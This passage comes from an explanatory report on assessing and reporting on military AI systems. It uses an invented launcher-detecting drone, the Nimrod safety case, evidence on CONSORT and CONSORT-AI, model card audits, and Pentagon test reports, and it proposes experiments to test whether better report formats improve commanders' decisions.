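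| 7 of 675 other vehicles wrongly flagged | Treat an alarm as a reason to look, never as a reason to fire. | Plan staff for 110 to 200 alarms per 10,000 vehicles. | About 10 in 11 alarms will be false. Many may be fuel tankers. |
| Half the answers wrong in snow | Do not search with it in snow. | Do not buy this version for an Arctic brigade. | In snow, ignore the alarms and search the pictures yourself. |
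| No failures in 30 flights | Avoid flying over crowded places. | To show 99% reliability, pay for 269 more flights. All must succeed. | Report every crash or straying at once. |
| No trials with operators | Have a supervisor check that operators open every picture. | Pay for a trial with ordinary crews. | Keep checking, even after a long run of false alarms. |

Some of the advice depends on calculations that the reader shouldn't have to do. If there are ten launchers on a road and the drone has a 95% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That is why the commander's version warns about roads without alarms. The buyer's range of 110 to 200 alarms comes from the measured false alarm rate and its upper bound. Checking 200 alarms at two minutes each would take nearly 7 hours, so if a buyer planned for only 110, the crews could have no time to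 check.

The army should retest the drone if:

- the manufacturer changes the recognition software or the camera
- a unit wants to use it at night, in snow or in any other condition that the tests don't support
- operators count more than 200 false alarms per 10,000 vehicles in clear weather
- a drone crashes or leaves its assigned area
- the enemy introduces a new launcher or starts using decoys.

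Operators will notice extra false alarms because they see every one, but they won't see the launchers that the drone misses. On the road in the example, the drone misses one launcher for about every 20,000 vehicles, so finding a single miss by checking pictures at two minutes each would typically take more than 600 hours. The army would do better to park 20 dummy launchers on a training area every few months and see how many the drone finds.

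It would then have to decide how many misses should trigger a full retest. If it chooses four, a drone that still finds 95% of launchers has a 2% chance of triggering a needless retest, but one that has slipped to 75% has a 23% chance of not triggering one. If it chooses three, those chances become 8% and 9%. Richard and colleagues consider setting this kind of threshold a main unsolved problem for AI agents, whose behavior is much harder to count than missed launchers.

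### The Nimrod safety case

Writing out an argument doesn't guarantee that anybody will think about it. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a compartment without fire suppression, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. According to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

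Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that this assumption turned the work into a paperwork exercise. Thirty years without such a fire were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, it was aging, and the air force had begun to fly it harder.

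In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's base knew it existed, so the crews and mechanics who knew most about the aircraft had no part in it.

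Critics think the method itself encourages this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarizes the objections of Nancy Leveson, the best known of them. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest, and that they often start after the important design decisions have been made. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins agree that bias is a risk, but reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

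The inquiry found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases in a different form. That finding is a judgment about something that never happened, so it won't satisfy a critic who thinks most safety cases will be careless. But without a safety case, the air force would still have had to decide whether the Nimrod was safe, and the same officials might have relied on its 30 years of flying without writing anything down.

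Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would ask what could go wrong. He also wanted the armed services to write their own, with a major role for crews and mechanics, instead of paying a contractor. This would bring in better knowledge, but it wouldn't remove the bias, as the US Army's evaluations of its own Sergeant York suggest.

The people who write a report therefore need somebody to challenge them. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, was partly responsible for the failure. An independent challenger has to examine the substance of the report, have the skill and access to do so, and gain nothing from agreeing. A second team could do this by writing a countercase, an argument that the system is not acceptable. For the drone, that team would start with the snow pictures, the tankers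 and the untested operators.

### Length, secrecy and speed

A report with all this detail may go unread. The Nimrod project team didn't read the manufacturer's reports carefully, according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote military safety cases often padded them to justify an invoice or to give them a "thud factor", and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. AI makes padding easier, and ONR now expects operators to disclose where they used it to write a safety case.

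The usual remedy is to arrange the documents in layers. ONR describes a typical safety case as having a top report that makes sense by itself and points to the more detailed ones. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the regulator also merged two of its own guides in June 2026 to cut needless complexity and repetition. But a short summary can mislead, like the one that called Boeing's sensor "excellent". The top page should therefore include the worst relevant result. If the drone report had room for only two numbers, one should come from the snow pictures.

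Detail can also help an enemy, for example by revealing that the drone is useless in snow. The army could put the weaknesses in a classified annex and release an open report that gives the task, the software version, the amount of testing and the name of the evaluator. The open report should state that the annex restricts how units may use the drone. Otherwise outsiders will think the good results are the only results. Restricting the annex can also keep it from people who need it. ONR's guide notes that the Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at one of the manufacturer's sites. The drone's operators have to know that it is useless in snow, even if this means giving them the warning without the data behind it.

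A more rigorous report takes longer to write, and troops may die while they wait for the system. Kapusta and colleagues nevertheless expect assurance cases to speed up fielding, because developers would know in advance what they had to show. They write that separate offices can currently make a developer repeat tests or write several slightly different reports. Faster fielding is plausible, but they cite no program where this has happened, and the Nimrod case took almost four years.

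A narrow claim saves time more reliably. The army doesn't have to wait for snow trials before it uses the drone in clear weather, because the report makes no claim about snow beyond the warning. It still has to find out whether operators keep checking the alarms, which a trial with ordinary crews could begin to show within weeks. If the danger is too urgent to wait for that trial, the army can send the drone out with supervisors watching the operators, and record what they see as evidence for the next version of the report.

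## Do reporting standards improve reports and decisions?

Medical journals that endorse a reporting checklist publish more complete reports than other journals, though researchers cannot be sure the checklist is the reason. There is much less evidence that better reports lead to better decisions. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether they improve the decisions of commanders and weapons buyers.

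A standard can fail at three points. Suppose the army tells the drone's testers to report results by weather. The testers comply if they fill in the section on snow. The report becomes more complete only if they write that the drone got half its snow pictures wrong, rather than just "tested in snow". The decision improves only if the commander of the Arctic brigade reads this and stops searching with the drone when it snows. Researchers have mostly studied compliance and completeness, which they can measure by reading the reports.

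### The checklist for clinical trials

In a randomized clinical trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results. In the mid-1990s, an international group of researchers, statisticians and journal editors wrote the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) because they were worried about how poorly these trials were reported. CONSORT consists of a checklist (25 items in the 2010 version) and a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and were included in the results.

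One item is allocation concealment, meaning the doctors enrolling patients cannot find out which treatment the next patient will get. Without concealment, a doctor who believes in a new drug might steer healthier patients toward it, making the drug look better than it is. Readers can judge this risk only if the report describes what the researchers did to prevent it.

*Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. The endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, but only five differences were statistically significant. One was the total score. The table shows the other four, along with two items on which endorsing journals did no better. Its figures come from a shorter version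 of the review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012).

| What the report should describe | How often endorsing journals' trials did so, relative to other journals' | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 times | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 times | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random order | 1.59 times | 1.38 to 1.84 |
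| Scientific background | 1.07 times | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 times | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Which patients could take part | 0.95 times | 0.56 to 1.62 |

Authors may describe the treatments and patients even when no one asks them to. If so, a checklist helps most with details they would otherwise forget or prefer to leave out. In a weapons test, these might be the sample size and any abandoned trials.

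Even where endorsing journals did much better, many of their trial reports were still inadequate. For example, 45% adequately described allocation concealment, compared with 22% in other journals.

Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist to authors, and they had too little information to study whether editors enforced it. Strict enforcement might therefore achieve more than these figures suggest. The review team disclosed that three of its members led the CONSORT group and a fourth worked for it. They cautiously concluded that endorsement "may benefit" completeness, but *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which introduced a later version for AI, credits CONSORT with a "significant positive impact".

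### What else could explain the improvement

Many researchers test a checklist by comparing reports from before and after its publication. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* did this for trials of certain dietary fibers and heart disease risk. Reports from 2010 onward, when the revised CONSORT checklist appeared, included 15 of 36 items significantly more often than earlier reports did. But other things also changed over those years, including pressure on researchers to register their trials in advance, and registration was one of the 15 items. The first version of CONSORT also dates from 1996, so the earlier period was not free of it.

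The choice of comparison can matter a lot. Suppose a group of journals endorses a checklist, and the share of their trials that describe allocation concealment rises from 30% to 50%. In journals that never endorse it, the share rises from 25% to 40% over the same years.

| Comparison | Apparent effect of the checklist |
|---|---|
| Endorsing journals, before and after | 50 − 30 = 20 points |
| Endorsing and other journals, afterward | 50 − 40 = 10 points |
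| Difference between the two groups' improvements | (50 − 30) − (40 − 25) = 5 points |

The last method accounts for both the general improvement and the endorsing journals' head start. It still assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which may be wrong if the journals that endorse checklists are also hiring better editors. None of the evaluations that Turner and colleagues reviewed assigned journals or authors at random, and fewer than 8% adjusted for other possible causes.

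### Trials of medical AI

CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, adds 14 items to the 37 items and sub-items of the 2010 CONSORT reporting checklist, for trials in which the treatment involves AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 later trials against all of these items. The median trial met 90% of them.

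Despite that figure, only 20% of the trial reports gave the version of the algorithm tested, which is a serious gap. A report could omit the version and still meet 50 of the 51 items, or 98%, but a hospital could not tell from it whether the software on sale is the version tested.

| AI-specific item | Trials that met it |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the AI | 100% |
| How its output contributed to decisions | 100% |
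| Analysis of its errors, or a reason for having none | 77% |
| How the researchers handled poor or missing input data | 63% |
| Whether and how others can access the AI or its code | 42% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% |

Even these figures may flatter the reports, because Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial.

It is also unclear how much of the 90% is due to CONSORT-AI. Only 10 of the 65 trial reports mentioned using it, and 41 mentioned no reporting guideline at all. The median score was 96% for the 10 and 84% for the 41, but careful authors may be more likely both to use a checklist and to write complete reports. Completeness did not rise detectably with publication date, though the trials covered only a few years.

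The evidence on enforcement has a similar problem. Trials in journals that required authors to use CONSORT 2010 met a median of 92% of all items, compared with 82% in journals that did not. The difference was 11 percentage points on the items from the 2010 checklist, but it was also 7 points on the AI-specific items, which that checklist does not contain. Requiring the older checklist may have prompted some authors to look up the newer one. Otherwise, much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of journals that have such requirements, or the researchers who publish in them.

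Only two of the trials appeared in journals that required CONSORT-AI itself. Both met every item, which is encouraging, but two trials are far too few to show that the requirement works. Even when a journal's instructions require CONSORT-AI, its editors may not check manuscripts against it.

### Model cards that say little

Most developers who share AI models face less pressure to follow reporting standards than medical researchers do. Many publish their models on the website Hugging Face, where they can attach a model card. Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 of these cards in a 2024 study. Later audits have examined smaller samples in more detail or used software to check documentation on a large scale.

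*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's design, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. Only about 60% covered uses for which the model was unsuitable, and about 20% covered how people could interpret its decisions. A card for the launcher-hunting drone that left out unsuitable uses would lack the warning about snow.

An audit can overstate quality if it counts only the sections that developers have filled in. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied machine-readable inventories of the parts and documentation of Hugging Face models. It found the largest gaps in the fields drawn from model cards. Only 19 inventories had an entry for energy consumption, and none used the fields for the amount of energy or its unit. According to the paper, a description field can also contain text that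 gives readers little information.

A complete model card doesn't mean the model is good. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 cards by hand and compared them with the models' measured performance. Better-documented models performed slightly better, but the relationship was too weak for a buyer to rely on. An honest card for a poor model should be as complete as one for a good model, so the weak relationship isn't a fault in the cards. It becomes a problem if buyers treat a complete card as a sign of quality.

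*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) addresses the blank sections in model cards by having a language model write the cards. This could save developers time and recover details scattered across papers and code. But a language model cannot supply results from snow trials that nobody ran, and its fluent text could make the missing results harder to notice.

Hugging Face is an imperfect guide to what would happen in defense. Many of its contributors are students and hobbyists with no customer waiting for the documentation, whereas an army can refuse to pay a contractor until the model card is complete. Even then, someone has to check that the completed card contains useful information.

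### Incomplete reports in the Pentagon

The Department of Defense Inspector General once proposed a checklist for the people who write the Pentagon's test reports. Its audit *Operational Testing Performed on Weapons Systems* (1996) found that 16 of the 65 system summaries in the test office's annual report were incomplete or inconsistent. In one of these, on an Army logistics system, the test office wrote that it had not yet evaluated the data but knew of no significant issue that would prevent full production. The same month, the Army's testers reported that the system was neither effective nor suitable.

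The auditors attributed such faults partly to how the office prepared its writers. Twelve of its 26 action officers, who monitored and reported on weapons programs, came from military units and generally had no experience testing or buying weapons. They learned on the job and used old annual reports as models. The office had issued written guidance in September 1995, but the Department of Defense Inspector General thought the guidance should also state what each summary must include and provide a checklist.

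The auditors found a more basic gap. In the test documents for all 15 systems they examined, the services had not adequately assessed how a test's limits affected its conclusions. The Air Force, for example, had tested a missile targeting system for the F-16 only in the desert, although crews would have to use it worldwide. The test office's director replied that there was no sign that decision-makers had lacked essential information. The auditors disagreed, but they did not compare decisions made with this information to decisions made without it.

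Eight years earlier, GAO had found faults in every test office report it reviewed. Comparing that result with the later 16 out of 65 cannot show whether reporting had improved, because GAO and the later auditors checked different things. GAO compared statements about six weapons with detailed test evidence, while the later auditors judged whether short summaries were complete and consistent.

### Did test reports change weapons programs?

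GAO's 1988 review also examined whether the test office affected production decisions about the six weapons. In three cases, the office supported the decision to produce. In a fourth, the Army proposed canceling its Aquila drone before the office's report was due.

In the fifth case, a scout helicopter, the test report may have improved the decision. The test office concluded that the helicopter was effective in only one of its three planned roles, and the Pentagon bought 179 instead of the 578 the Army wanted. But three other Pentagon offices had also criticized the helicopter, so the Pentagon might have cut the purchase even without the report.

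The sixth was a targeting pod for aircraft flying at night. The test office told the Air Force that the tests did not justify full production, but that the office would not have to report to Congress yet if the Air Force bought no more than 81 pods a year. The Air Force had planned to buy exactly 81 in the first year, so it did not change its purchase, and the office postponed its report.

GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) was more favorable to the test office. It studied 13 weapons and found that the office had generally made testing more thorough and realistic. For example, the office required soldiers to carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a faulty pin and wiring assembly, which the Army redesigned. This is good evidence for independent oversight, but a better test revealed the fault,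 which a better-written report on the old test would not have done.

Unfavorable reports did not necessarily stop production. They sometimes had other effects, as the table shows.

| System | What the test office found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| M1A2 tank | Unreliable and unsafe: the turret moved without a command and a machine gun fired by accident | Officials approved full production. The Army changed the design, and later tests found the safety faults resolved. |
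| Joint STARS surveillance aircraft | Met 18 of 71 performance criteria; the other 53 needed more testing | Officials approved full production but ordered more tests. |
| C-17 transport aircraft | Immature software and unmet airdrop goals | Officials approved full production. As of 1997 the Army had not approved mass parachute drops from C-17s in close formation. |

The C-17 case comes closest to showing that test results affected how people used a system. Tests confirmed that turbulence from one aircraft could collapse the parachutes of soldiers jumping from another. The Army could still use the C-17 for other work while avoiding the dangerous formation, much as a brigade could use the drone only in clear weather. But the Army had taken part in the testing and did not depend on the written report alone.

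The test office also corrected misleading wording. When hills blocked the Joint STARS radar's view of an area, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report". The office objected because the radar could not see the area. A commander reading that phrase could have concluded that the area was empty.

GAO had no comparison group of weapons developed without the test office, so it could not tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway. Approving a weapon after a bad report can be sensible, so the number of programs officials stopped is a poor measure of whether they used the reports well.

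A better reporting format does not help readers who get the information too late or not at all. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), more than half of the planned Columbia-class submarines will be on contract before the first one completes its initial operational tests. Officials from the commands that crew, train and equip ships told GAO that they were not well informed about test results, partly because they had no place on the teams that plan the tests. GAO recommended consistent representation for them, but the Navy did not agree.

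### How to test whether a report improves decisions

Staff colleges, which train mid-career officers, would be a practical place to present the same evidence in different formats and compare the officers' decisions.

Researchers could assign each officer at random to one of three reports on the invented drone, all based on the same tests:

- a conventional report that opens with "93.2% accurate" and mentions limited testing in snow
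- the same report with the full results for each condition in an annex
- the same report and annex, with the one-page summary from the previous section in front.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether a more complete report helps, and comparing the second and third would show whether putting the important findings first helps. The conventional report should be a good example, because an improvement over a poor one would prove little.

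Each officer would then consider several situations and decide in each whether to use the drone. Before the trial, a panel of testers and experienced commanders would agree on which decisions the evidence supports.

| Situation | Decision the evidence supports | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, with operators free to check every alarm | Use the drone | Too little trust |
| Snow | Search another way | Too much trust |
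| Clear day, with nobody free to check alarms | Do not act on the alarms | Too much trust |
| Night | Ask for a trial, or search another way | Treating untested conditions as safe |

The first situation is essential. Without it, a report that frightened officers into never using the drone would get a perfect score.

The main measure could be whether officers make the right decision about snow. Suppose 50% of those with one report do so, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs:

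(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² = 166.4

That means 167 officers per group, or 501 in all. Correcting for the two comparisons would raise the number somewhat. The West Point experiment had 236 cadets, less than half of 501, so several colleges might have to take part.

Medical researchers have used a similar design to study report writing. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a trial that randomly gave some authors a tool for making a customized checklist and others only a tool for drawing the patient diagram. The authors, the editors and the people who scored the articles did not know who was in which group. The people scoring decisions in the drone trial should also not know which report each officer read.

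Some officers should make their decisions a month after reading the report, without it in front of them, because a commander in the field may have to rely on memory. Researchers should also record how long each officer spends reading, because a report that takes three hours to read may be no use to a commander under attack, even if it helps a buyer make better decisions.

Researchers should study buyers in a separate trial that includes information on cost and schedule and a program manager who argues for the purchase. The buyers could buy the drone, buy it only for clear-weather units, pay for more tests or reject it. Hundreds of purchasing officials may be hard to recruit, so each official could judge several invented systems, with a randomly chosen report format for each system. An official who has seen the one-page summary may start looking for the same facts in a conventional report,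 so the researchers should also analyze each official's first decision separately.

Officers in a classroom know that nobody will die if they choose badly. The army could therefore repeat the trial in a field exercise with working drones, after warning every unit about any known danger. If the units with the one-page summary still used the drone in snow as often as the others, the army would have reason to try something other than a better report, such as software that turns off the alarms when it snows.
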